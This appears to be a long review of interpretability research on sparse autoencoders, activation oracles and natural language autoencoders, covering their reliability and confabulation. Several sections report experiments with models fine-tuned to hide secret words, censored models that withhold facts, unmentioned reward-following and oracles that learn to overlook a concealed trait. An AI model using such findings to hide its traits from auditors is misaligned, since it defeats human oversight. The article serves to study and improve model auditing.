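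First letters are a convenient test because the right answer is obvious. If an SAE had a feature for deception, absorption could leave it inactive on some kinds of deception, and an auditor who relied on it to detect deception would not know which kinds it missed.

### Different seeds, different features

Training an SAE starts from random numbers set by a seed. If SAEs found the one true set of features, the seed shouldn't matter much. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their seeds, then matched their features one to one. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder weights and decoder direction both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same feature in the other SAE.

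SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared only 30% of their features. SAEs trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M, with 32,000 features each, shared 42%. Even among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one had no match in the other eight.

Many of the unmatched features had good labels. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. Its nearest partner in the other SAE responded to fragments of longer words. A single SAE can therefore miss interpretable features that another run would have found. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activations, rather than a complete list of the features a model uses. An auditor who checks a verbalizer's description against SAE features is using one such division.

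Overlap between runs was higher for older ReLU SAEs than for TopK ones. It rose with longer training and fell as the SAEs got larger. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that when an SAE with only 15 features was trained five times, an average of 93.3% of features matched between runs.

Training length matters for the random baselines too. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares the agreement between seeds with the agreement expected between random sets of directions. It found that with limited training, reconstruction could appear finished while agreement was still within 1.5% of the random level. Korznikov and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens, a sixteenth of the 8 billion that Paulo and Belrose used for Pythia. Longer training might have given the fully trained SAEs a clearer lead over the random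 baselines, although nobody has shown this.

### Different sizes, different features

A larger SAE often splits a feature into more specific ones. Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a small l. Splitting does little harm, because a researcher can find both features and combine them, but it makes it unclear which size of SAE gives the model's own concepts. Other researchers trained a second SAE on the directions of the first and broke a feature for "Einstein" into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

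Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that there is a correct set of features to find. They assume that every activation is a sparse combination of fixed directions, each representing a concept, and prove that if the concepts occur in rich enough combinations, there is essentially only one efficient way to describe the activations. Any exact description with a smaller set of features must sometimes use at least twice as many at once as the original description. The combinations matter because someone who always sees trees beside pavements might use one word for both, but would need more words once a tree appeared alone.

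The theorem doesn't prove that real models satisfy its assumption, so Peng and colleagues tested predictions derived from it. If larger SAEs recover more of the true features, starting with the most common, then a small SAE's features should reappear in every larger one. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single list of numbers. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature SAEs had a match in all five larger sizes.

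They also trained SAEs on different collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of the directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard method of summarising data that isn't designed to find sparse features.

The theory also predicts that general features lost to splitting will return in larger SAEs, and in some cases they did. On one of the embedding models, an SAE with 512 features had a feature for texts starting with "a", which was active on 96% of those starting with "ab". With 2,048 features, the corresponding feature was active on only 24% of them, and a separate "ab" feature had taken over. At the largest sizes, detection of the general category improved again. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller SAEs more active features, which suggests that too strict a limit on active features had caused it.

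This result is more encouraging than Chanin and colleagues' finding that wider SAEs had more absorption and that changing size or sparsity was unlikely to fix it. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the studies used different kinds of model and different measures, and Peng and colleagues tested larger SAEs. We don't yet know whether the recovery seen in embedding models also happens in models that write text.

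The theory fits some of the seed results too. Larger SAEs learn more of the rare features, which are harder to recover reliably, and Paulo and Belrose found that the rarest features were the least likely to be shared. But they also found many unshared features that were active quite often, which the theory doesn't easily explain. Persistence across SAE sizes doesn't resolve the objection from random networks either. A feature for a common word would presumably persist even if the network had random weights, because the word would still be common in the text.

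### What the SAE leaves out

The fully trained SAE on Gemma 2 2B had an FVE of 0.852, so its features left nearly 15% of the variance unexplained. Training a larger SAE may not remove all of this error. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes earlier evidence that the error falls as SAEs get larger but levels off above zero. The paper divides the error in SAEs for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model into three parts. The first comes from features that the SAE hasn't learned, which a larger one might add. The second is a linear error, which a linear map can predict from the activation, and the third is a nonlinear error, which it can't. Choosing the feature strengths more carefully for each activation improved the FVE but reduced the nonlinear error only slightly.

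Researchers who trace a model's computation through SAE features usually add the SAE's reconstruction error back as an extra component, because leaving it out would change the model's output. Part of their explanation then depends on this error, which has no label.

One way to avoid the error is to use the model's own neurons, which need no extra training, instead of an SAE. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used those inside the MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B. They looked for the smallest set of units that could preserve the model's choice between singular and plural verbs when they replaced everything else with average values. About 200 neurons preserved the choice almost perfectly, and it took about as many SAE features to do the same. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because they used the MLP layer's output instead of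 its neurons, and the information in the output is spread over many more numbers.

This weakens the argument that researchers need SAEs to get a compact explanation. It doesn't show that each neuron has a single clear meaning, and verb agreement is a simple behaviour.

### Better tests

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) partly defends sparse probing, one of the tests that Korznikov and colleagues criticised. He trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, some arranged in hierarchies like "short" and "starts with S". SAEs whose directions matched the true ones more closely mostly scored higher on sparse probing. On tasks that combined several features, the rank correlation was between 0.48 and 0.87.

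However, SAEs can score almost perfectly on this test without matching the true features closely. When the probe could use 16 SAE features to detect a single true one, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99, although their average cosine similarity with the true features ranged from only 0.56 to 0.79. A partly random SAE could therefore score nearly as well as a trained one on an easy probing task, even if the trained one had learned much better directions.

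Two other tests in SAEBench, the standard set of SAE benchmarks, did worse. The first measures whether removing SAE features can correct a deliberately biased probe. It ranked an artificial SAE with perfect features below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. The second measures whether removing features damages the probe for one concept without damaging the probes for related concepts. In some settings, scores on both tests fell as SAEs trained for longer.

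The most reliable test was a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of the usual five. It distinguished SAEs with very different designs but was unreliable for small variations on one design. When Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka SAEs with three seeds each, only seven of 34 measures showed a difference between the designs clearly larger than chance, and four of those measured only reconstruction. On several of the others, a different design scored best with each seed.

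## When a language model describes activations, whose knowledge is it reporting?

A sparse autoencoder's features still need names, whereas a verbalizer is a language model that describes an activation in words. However, a language model can write something plausible about Alice's birthplace whether or not it got any information from the activation.

### How an activation gets into a prompt

The simplest verbalizers, Patchscopes and SelfIE (both from 2024), need no training. In the procedure Li and colleagues describe, a researcher runs the target model on a text and records the activation at the last token. The researcher then gives the verbalizer, usually a copy of the target model, a second prompt, such as "The name of the city is". While the verbalizer processes this prompt, the researcher replaces one of its activations with the recorded one. The remaining layers run with the recorded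 activation in place, and the verbalizer completes the sentence. A copy can do this without training because its layers already work with activations in the target model's format.

LatentQA, also from 2024, adds training on conversations in which a system prompt gives the assistant a trait, such as acting like a pirate. The verbalizer receives activations from a conversation and a question, such as "What is the assistant's tone?", and learns to give the answer that follows from the system prompt.

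Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, broadened this training in the hope of getting a verbalizer that could answer any question about an activation. The prompt for an activation oracle gives the layer number, then one placeholder token for each recorded activation, then the question. Early in the oracle's processing, the researcher adds the recorded activations at the placeholders:

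new activation = a + |a| × (v ÷ |v|)

Here a is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder, v is the recorded activation, and the bars stand for length. For example, if a is (3, 4) and v is (0, 20), then a has length 5, and dividing v by its length gives (0, 1). The new activation is (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). The oracle therefore gets the direction of the recorded activation but not its length.

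The training set had about a million examples. Some came from LatentQA, and others were yes-or-no questions made from seven classification datasets. In the remaining examples, roughly 60% of the total, the oracle received activations from a stretch of text and had to predict the tokens just before or after it. This task needs no labels, so researchers can produce as many examples as they like, but it also gives the oracle a lot of practice at text inversion (recovering the input text from an activation).

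### What the oracles recovered

The oracle was trained only on activations from the original models, then tested on fine-tuned versions, most of which had learned something that their input never mentioned. Twenty versions of Gemma 2 9B, for example, each hinted at a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Its lead was smaller, 59% against 52%, on a model that received secret instructions in encoded form.

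In another test, Karvonen and colleagues subtracted the original model's activations from those of a fine-tuned version and gave the oracle the difference. On average, the oracle's descriptions let an auditing agent identify the subject of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice, even though the prompts were harmless. This matched the performance of an existing method that researchers must adjust for each task.

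They also fine-tuned models on the biographies of 100 invented people and prompted them with only "My name is" and a name. When asked about the person's favourite food or country of origin, the oracles were right about 14% of the time on the open models and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. Untrained copies of the open models scored about 5%. The input contained only a name, so text inversion can't explain these answers, and they are good evidence that an oracle sometimes reads information the target model has added. But most of the answers were wrong, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that an oracle will often answer "even when confidence is low".

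### The same score without the activations

Earlier evaluations of verbalizers used questions about well-known facts, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. Li and colleagues repeated six of these tasks on Llama 3.1 8B and added two baselines in which an ordinary copy of Llama answered the questions. In one it read the original text, and in the other it read a reconstruction of that text based on the activations at layer 15. The table gives the share of correct answers.

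| Question | Patchscopes | Trained on LatentQA | Text only | Reconstructed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Food's country | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Athlete's position | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Product's company | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Star's constellation | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
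| Average | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Patchscopes did worst even though the scoring favoured it. The team inserted the activation at every layer of the verbalizer in turn and counted a question as correct if any layer gave the right answer. The trained verbalizer did beat the text-only baseline on the two questions about athletes. Part of that lead may come from its shorter answers, since only the first 20 tokens counted. On a second model, Ministral 8B, the text-only baseline averaged 0.68 and the trained verbalizer 0.61.

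The reconstruction experiment used the activations from every token. Reconstructions from a single activation were much rougher, but answers based on them still matched Patchscopes on about half of the tasks.

These results discredit the tasks, but they don't prove that verbalizers work by text inversion. The activations for "United States" may well contain "dollar", but a copy of Llama that recovers only "United States" can produce "dollar" from its own knowledge.

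### When the two models have learned different facts

A fairer test needs facts that only the target model has learned. Li and colleagues wrote three versions of a set of biographies of invented people and fine-tuned a target model on each. In the original version, the attributes matched what people's names suggested. The second version shuffled the attributes so that names did not predict them. In the third, both the people and the attributes were fantasy.

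The verbalizer trained on LatentQA named the person's country correctly 72% of the time on the original version, 3% on the shuffled one and 0% on the fantasy one. On the fantasy version, neither it nor Patchscopes gave a correct answer about any of the six attributes. When the model had been trained on shuffled facts, the verbalizer's answers agreed better with the original, stereotypical facts than with the ones the model had learned.

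The team then reversed the situation by training the verbalizer on a fantasy set and giving it activations from a target model that had never seen those people. If a verbalizer only passed on what it read, it should score zero here. The trained verbalizer averaged 27% and Patchscopes 37%. When both models had learned the facts, the averages were 24% and 35%, so it made little difference whether the target model had learned them. (This set allowed at most ten values for each attribute, and some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses. But the verbalizer would have learned the list of possible answers from its own training too.)

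The zero scores on the fantasy version are harder to interpret. A linear probe the team trained on activations from the larger fantasy set averaged only 25%, so the activations may hold these facts in a form hard for any tool to read. Karvonen and colleagues noticed something similar in their fine-tuned models, which answered over 80% of open questions about the invented people but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions.

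Their oracles' scores of 14% and 35% also came from a shuffled set, which they built themselves because the original wasn't public. Li and colleagues' trained verbalizer scored between 0% and 8% on each attribute of their own shuffled version. The comparison is loose because the models and data differ. Broader training seems to have helped, but the answers are still not reliable.

### Why the verbalizer is usually a copy

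Using an unrelated model as the verbalizer doesn't solve the problem of shared facts in practice, because unrelated models are bad at reading the activations. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read activations from Llama, it scored between 0% and 20% on the six tasks in the table. Ministral does well on the same questions when it gets the text, so it scored poorly because it couldn't read Llama's activations.

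Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a model's advantage in explaining its own activations follows from the architecture. A copy of the target model uses the same activation space as the target, while any other model needs the activations translated first. The copy can therefore do better without the privileged access to itself that some researchers have inferred from the advantage.

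On one view, introspection in a strong sense requires a representation that is about another internal state, such as "my answer was a guess". Taking an activation as input isn't enough, because every layer of a language model does that. A model that classifies the sentiment of a film review also uses its internal states, but nobody thinks it is introspecting.

Experiments by Singh and colleagues show that ordinary processing can easily pass for introspection. Earlier work had found that models can sometimes tell when a researcher has injected a concept into their activations. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which they left the activations unchanged but used a prompt that urged the model to be obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B often reported this as an injection too. When it could also answer that the prompt had been manipulated, under one version of the instructions it classified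 40% of real injections correctly and attributed 38% to the prompt. The model seems to have detected something odd without being able to identify the cause.

This argument removes one reason for trusting oracles, but they can still be useful, because an oracle can give a correct reading without any introspection. An oracle made from a copy of Claude is a tool trained on Claude's activations, and its answers don't count as first-person reports.

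### Oracles on safety questions

Unlike questions about a secret word, most safety questions have no exact answer. When Jakkli and colleagues tried the released Qwen oracles on safety tasks in 2026, about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check, according to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*. An answer such as "the model is working through a problem" is hard to call wrong, but an auditor can't act on it.

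Pressing for something specific produced inventions. Asked to predict the answer to a sum before the target model had written it, the oracle kept giving "10" and "12", including on problems where the true answers were −8369 and 138. (The correct number may have ranked high among its other candidates, which nobody checked.)

Other tests controlled for text inversion. The researchers gave the target model complete word problems and versions with a necessary fact missing. They then gave the oracle only the activations from phrases, such as "No, because it's a", that appeared in the target's reasoning on both versions. An oracle that read the activations should have given different answers for the two versions, even though the tokens were the same. It gave the same classification in 53 of 54 cases and never identified the missing fact.

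They also asked the oracle why a model was about to abandon its line of reasoning. About 10% of the answers were both correct and specific, and about 5% remained after they removed the cases that a language model could solve using the preceding text. In a follow-up, they edited the earlier reasoning so that the model backtracked for a new reason, but left the tokens given to the oracle unchanged. The oracle sometimes updated its answer correctly, and every time it did, it repeated a keyword from just before those tokens.

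The most awkward result concerned censorship. Qwen models have learned about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, but often refuse to discuss them or make false statements about them. The oracle, a fine-tuned copy of Qwen that has learned the same facts, revealed some of this withheld information. On some prompts, it did so more readily when given no activations at all. Training it to answer questions had apparently weakened the censorship, so its answers showed that a copy of Qwen could discuss the subject, but not that the target model's activations represented it.

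The oracle also had some successes. When choosing among four possible reasons for backtracking, it was right 66% of the time, against 47% for a language model given only the same few tokens, though the test had just 15 questions. Researchers also pushed the target model's activations slightly towards a pirate theme, at a strength that barely changed the model's text. The oracle detected this, but a language model that read only the text did not.

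### The question as a clue

Oracles are also sensitive to how researchers phrase a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles from Claude Opus 4.6 and tested whether they could explain why a model had deliberately given a bad answer. Simple rewordings, such as asking whether the model had acted out of ethical concern instead of "Why did the assistant answer with this?", moved scores by about 10% in either direction.

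In one case, the target model was asked how to get past electronic locks. The oracle's explanation was that users choose the code "C4YOURSELF" because it is easy to remember, which had nothing to do with the model's reasons. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find such inventions harder to interpret than those of a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes an activation without being given a question. A question about whether a model thinks its user is Russian already contains the word "Russian", so an oracle can build a plausible answer around it. An unprompted mention of Russian is stronger evidence. Their oracles were trained with a minimal recipe based on LatentQA, which probably made both problems worse. Other verbalizers also work without a question, such as the one described in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), which receives only an activation and a fixed instruction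 to put it into words.

Asking an oracle how sure it is doesn't help us judge whether its answer is right. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* tested four oracles, with 8 to 27 billion parameters, on secret words. Depending on the oracle, 17% to 65% of the answers were correct. The oracles' numerical confidence ratings carried no useful information, and on Qwen 3.6 27B they were higher on average for wrong answers than for right ones.

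Repeating the question was a much better test of the oracle's answers than asking how confident it was. In one example, where the secret word was "blue", the oracle gave its confidence as 100% both when it was right and when it was wrong. Over twenty sampled answers, the right word came up 75% of the time in the case it got right, while its most common answer came up only 10% of the time in the case it got wrong. In free text, generic words such as "secret" compete with the right one. Giving the oracle a list of 20 candidate words and comparing their probabilities worked better still, and more than doubled the accuracy in the best case, but an auditor looking for an unknown problem has no such list.

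Agreement between samples shows that an oracle is consistent, but not that it has read the activation. For example, an oracle that answered "12" for every sum would always agree with itself, whatever the activation contained.

### Learning to leave something out

An auditor who suspects a model of hiding something might train an oracle on that model's own activations. This could be the only option if no earlier version of the model is available. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that this training can backfire.

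They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hint at one of five words ("leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book") without saying it. They then trained oracles that differed only in which model supplied the activations. The table shows how often each oracle identified the hidden word in the models that gave hints freely and were trained only on this game.

| The oracle's training activations came from | Exact word (%) | Exact word or close associate (%) |
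|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94 | 99 |
| A model hiding a different word | 71 | 86 |
| A model hiding the same word | 35 | 51 |

The 94% isn't comparable with the 21% that Karvonen and colleagues reported on a similar game. Karvonen's target models were trained mostly on ordinary chat, which probably made the secret word harder to find. Some of Bersia and Gaintseva's activations also came from hints the target model was writing, and a good hint reveals the word.

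The comparison between oracles is more informative. Each oracle became worse mainly at the word it was trained on, whereas general damage from training on the suspect model should have made it worse at every word. When a single model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on "leaf" still gave a fairly high probability to "moon" but not to "leaf", and the oracle trained on "moon" did the reverse.

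The word was still present in the oracle. A linear probe on the oracle's late layers identified it far more often than the one time in five expected from guessing. The probe may partly have detected which fine-tuned model the activations came from, a weakness that Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge in similar probes on the target models. Better evidence comes from removing the oracle's own fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23. This made the hidden word much more probable again, so the training had changed what the oracle did with the information.

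The paper doesn't identify the exact mechanism. One plausible explanation is that nearly every training activation contained a trace of "leaf" but "leaf" was almost never the right answer, so the oracle learned to ignore it. If so, an oracle could also learn to ignore any trait that affects all of a model's activations, including the kind an auditor is looking for. The oracle's uncertainty wouldn't reveal the problem, because the affected oracles were often confident in a wrong word.

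It isn't clear how widely this holds. The experiments used one small model and five words, and the differences were smaller for target models trained to refuse all questions about their secret. Every oracle did poorly on those models. Training the oracle on an earlier version of the target model, where one exists, would still be prudent.

### Better questions and better tests

*Building Better Activation Oracles*, by a team that includes Karvonen, responds to several of these failures. It attributes much of the vagueness to training on LatentQA. LatentQA's questions often concern details of a prompt that the activations may not contain, so the oracle learns to guess.

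The new questions come from the target model's written reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits a piece of reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the model's activations on it. For the task of predicting nearby tokens, *Building Better Activation Oracles* also replaces web pages with text that the target model wrote. The next words of a model's own reasoning depend partly on what it has already computed, unlike those of a web page, which depend on its author. Finally, the new oracles receive activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one, at twice the strength.

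To measure the effect, the team built AObench, a set of eleven tests. One gives the oracle identical tokens from different contexts and checks whether its answers differ. Others ask it to name a secret word, notice missing information, or predict the answer a model would give if someone interrupted its reasoning. Another checks whether the oracle gets the subject completely wrong, such as mistaking a problem about ice cubes for one about hen houses.

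On a scale adjusted so that guessing scores 0, the original recipe scored 0.244. Training on the model's own text raised this to 0.274, and the new questions alone raised it to 0.310. All the changes together raised it to 0.435. The specificity score rose from 0.076 to 0.205. The score for avoiding hallucination rose from 68.8% to 84.6%, though it fell at first because more specific answers are easier to get wrong. The team calls the capability gains marginal and the usability gains substantial. The team also designed the training questions and the benchmark, which both draw heavily on written reasoning, so the improvement may be smaller on other kinds of text.

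Some of the earlier failures may have come from how researchers scored the answers. Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" whatever the question, which can reduce their accuracy to chance even when the probabilities behind the answers are informative. On detecting sycophancy (giving the answer a user seems to want), the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUROC of 0.83. Scoring can't be the whole explanation, because the AUROC was only 0.60 in the earlier sycophancy test, which used 20 prompts and a larger model.

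The oracle also does worse when it is given too few activations. The original oracle's explanations of backtracking scored 1.26 out of 5 when it was given activations from only the last token. They scored 2.10 when it was given the last 50 tokens, which was better than the score of an ordinary copy of Qwen that had the full text. A longer stretch of activations also makes text inversion easier, but that can't explain why the oracle beat a model that already had all the text.

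A stricter baseline may remove that lead. Early in the project, the team trained a copy of the model on the same questions but gave it the preceding text instead of the activations. It did about as well as the oracle, though the team doesn't consider this strong evidence. Even if the result holds, the oracle could still be reading the activations, because a copy that processes the same text can compute much the same activations itself. *Building Better Activation Oracles* concludes that if it does hold, oracles would still be useful for finding out what a particular activation contains or for auditing a different model, but would be no better than the text for monitoring.

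## If a description lets the activation be rebuilt, is the description true?

Activation oracles can learn only from questions whose answers researchers already know. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) avoids this limit because its training rewards any description from which a second model, the reconstructor, can rebuild the activation. The description must contain a good deal of information about the original activation if the rebuilt one is close to it. But experiments since the method's publication in May 2026 give strong reasons to doubt that the description is also true.

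### How an NLA learns to write

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make both models from copies of the target model. The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt with the activation in place of one word, and writes four or five short snippets about it. The reconstructor is a copy that stops at the layer the activation came from. It reads the description, and a trained affine map turns its own activation at the last token into a guess at the original. Training reduces the average of:

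loss = |h − rebuilt h|²

Here h is the original activation, which the researchers first rescale to length 1. The NLA therefore works only with an activation's direction.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer is harder to train because its output is text, and nobody can change a word by a tiny amount to see whether the loss falls, so it learns by reinforcement learning. For the open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation and gets a larger reward for those with a smaller reconstruction error. Suppose four descriptions give errors of 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3. The average is 0.4, so training makes the description with an error of 0.3 more likely and the one with 0.5 less likely, without any check on whether the descriptions are true.

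Plain copies of the target model wrote nonsense, because a language model does not normally receive one of its own later activations in place of a word. So the team gave both models a warm start. They cut passages off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5, which saw only the text, to list the features a language model would use to predict what came next. For a passage on Korean history that broke off in the middle of "Joseon", the list included the formal style of a chronicle and the need to finish the dynasty's name. The verbalizer learned to write such a list from the target model's activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the list.

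Before reinforcement learning begins, the verbalizer has already learned to write what Claude would guess about a text. The warm start typically gave a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. During reinforcement learning, a penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from its initial wording. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions became garbled even as the FVE rose. The reconstruction loss does nothing to keep the English readable, so readability depends on the warm start and the penalty.

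Chalnev (2026), in *Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles*, independently developed much the same method, using a warm start based on answering questions and predicting nearby tokens. Chalnev was less impressed with the results, finding that the outputs were often plausible but lost a lot of information and were usually guesses about the surrounding text instead of good descriptions of the activation.

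### What Anthropic's own checks found

To measure confabulation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 compare the NLA's claims with that text. About 64% of claims about themes were right, but only 28% of claims about named entities and 24% about details. Most of the false claims were related to the text's subject. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

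Claims were more likely to be true if they also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, so the team puts more trust in repeated themes than in details that appear once. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but repetition isn't independent confirmation. Neighbouring activations reflect much of the same text and the same verbalizer describes them all, so any systematic error it makes would recur too.

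The team also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim did more damage on average than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim did more damage if it was related to the text. If training favours true claims, confabulation should become rarer as training continues, but the rate stayed roughly flat.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim's wording comes to the right region of activation space, and that true claims do better only because they usually come closest. A false claim whose wording came close would then score almost as well as a true one. The deletion results fit this account, though they were noisy and covered only claims about the input.

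Two models trained together might also start using English words as a code. If the code depended on exact wording, rewriting the descriptions should make the reconstruction much worse. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their snippets or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Summarising them in two or three sentences lowered it a lot, but that could be because a summary leaves out information.

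The descriptions agreed well with the SAE features active on the same text. As training went on, another model also got better at answering questions from the descriptions. Some of these gains were small, such as a rise in accuracy from 83% to 86% on a set of classification questions. The team points out that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all of these questions, so the scores don't rule out text inversion.

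### Steering with an edited description

Since the reconstructor turns text into activations, researchers can also use it to intervene on the target model. They edit a description, rebuild an activation from each version, and push the target model's activation along the difference:

push = activation rebuilt from the edited text − activation rebuilt from the original text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this while Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about someone who "saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that Claude had planned its rhyme. The team changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese throughout the description, then applied the push at the line break. With a strong enough push, Claude stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and produced "mouse" or "house" roughly half the time, though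 some of the other completions were odd. Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5 at a layer that earlier research had linked to planning.

Because the edited text contained the word "mouse", the push may simply have made that word more likely. The team's other steering experiment doesn't have this problem. The system prompt had a rule rewarding even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and pushed at the token that ended the rule, odd answers became much more common. A random push had less effect. Neither word names a number, so the push must have affected something that links the reward to the choice. However, the behaviour changed with small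 details of the prompt and didn't seem to reproduce through Anthropic's public interface.

Šekrst and Geld accept that the state influences Claude's choice, but they question whether the state is a belief about rewards. The push carries the content of the edit, so Claude may respond to the push as it would to a prompt announcing a penalty.

The argument has another gap, because the push depends only on the two texts and the reconstructor. If the reconstructor can turn "even numbers are penalised" into a suitable activation, the push could work even if the verbalizer had misdescribed Claude's original state. These experiments are therefore better evidence that the reconstructor can turn text into activations than that the verbalizer can describe activations accurately.

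### How much is made up?

Anthropic released NLAs for four open models, which let other researchers measure confabulation. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) had a language model split each description into single claims and check them against the text the target model had read. In a separate test, they gave the same language model only the description and had it pick the text's true continuation from ten options.

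| Target model | Claims the text contradicts or doesn't support (%) | Share of the description those claims take up (%) | Correct continuation chosen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6 | 74.8 | 98.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1 | 67.5 | 96.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.3 | 55.4 | 98.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.4 | 56.9 | 99.0 |

The descriptions were very informative even though more than three quarters of their claims failed the check. For example, one text gave the real name of someone who performs as Jonn Hart. The description correctly indicated that the text was giving a person's real name, but it supplied three different wrong names. That description is enough to choose between ten continuations, but it would badly mislead anyone who wanted the name.

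The failure rates may be somewhat too high. A claim passes only if the text states or implies it, so an accurate claim by the NLA about what the target model was computing could count as a failure.

Lek and colleagues also trained NLAs on three open models. As the FVE rose, the descriptions became better at separating similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", but unsupported claims and writing defects also became more common. In Anthropic's own models, the rate of false claims stayed flat, so the increase may not be universal. Still, neither team saw the decline in such claims that we would expect if training rewarded truth.

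### Starting from false guesses

Varying the warm start tests more directly whether reconstruction forces an NLA to be accurate. Lek and colleagues cite research showing that NLAs with different starting points can rebuild activations about equally well even though their descriptions differ greatly in plausibility. In the most striking case, researchers asked Claude to make every statement in its guesses false, then trained an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on them in the usual way.

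After the warm start, this NLA had an FVE of 0.33, compared with 0.61 for the ordinary NLA, which had started from sincere guesses. By the end of reinforcement learning it had almost caught up, at 0.68 against 0.70, but 99.3% of its claims were still implausible (they didn't fit the text). The ordinary NLA's share of plausible claims fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end.

Reinforcement learning removes some kinds of nonsense. When Claude ended every guess with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, the NLA dropped the sentence within the first 100 of about 780 training steps. A sentence that never changes gives the reconstructor no information and takes up limited space in the description. But a false claim that varies with the text can survive, because the reconstructor may learn which activations it tends to accompany.

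A few accurate words may also account for most of the reconstruction. Claude's false guesses nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly, even when everything around it was invented. Another NLA, trained only on the final snippet of each sincere guess, which describes the end of the passage, reached an FVE of 0.67.

These experiments all used one small model and a fifth of the documents that Anthropic had used for that model. Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 made far more accurate claims, yet its FVE was only about 0.61. So an auditor can't use FVE to judge which of two NLAs makes more accurate claims.

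### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld explain such results by distinguishing between identifying a state and saying what it does. Suppose a description says that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that this state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the list of words. If so, we could delete the part about bad news, or replace it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the reconstruction would be just as good. We could tell these versions apart by intervening on the state, because they imply different changes in the model's behaviour.

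Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much individual claims in a description affect the rebuilt activation, using the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. A language model replaced only one specific claim in a description with a false alternative, and Dingeto then rebuilt the activation from the edited description. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the original descriptions scored 0.84. Changing a claim lowered the score by more than 0.05 for only 2.1% of the 1,517 claims, and by more than 0.02 for 4.2%.

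These figures are lower bounds, because reconstruction is not very sensitive to any one claim. In a related control, Dingeto's method recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But other edits to the descriptions point the same way:

| Edit to the description | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 |
| Mask the content words | 0.04 |

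The score clearly depends on the description's topic but hardly at all on any one detail, partly because the activations contain few details. After correction for guessing, linear probes recovered specific facts about the text with around 6% accuracy, compared with 18% for its gist.

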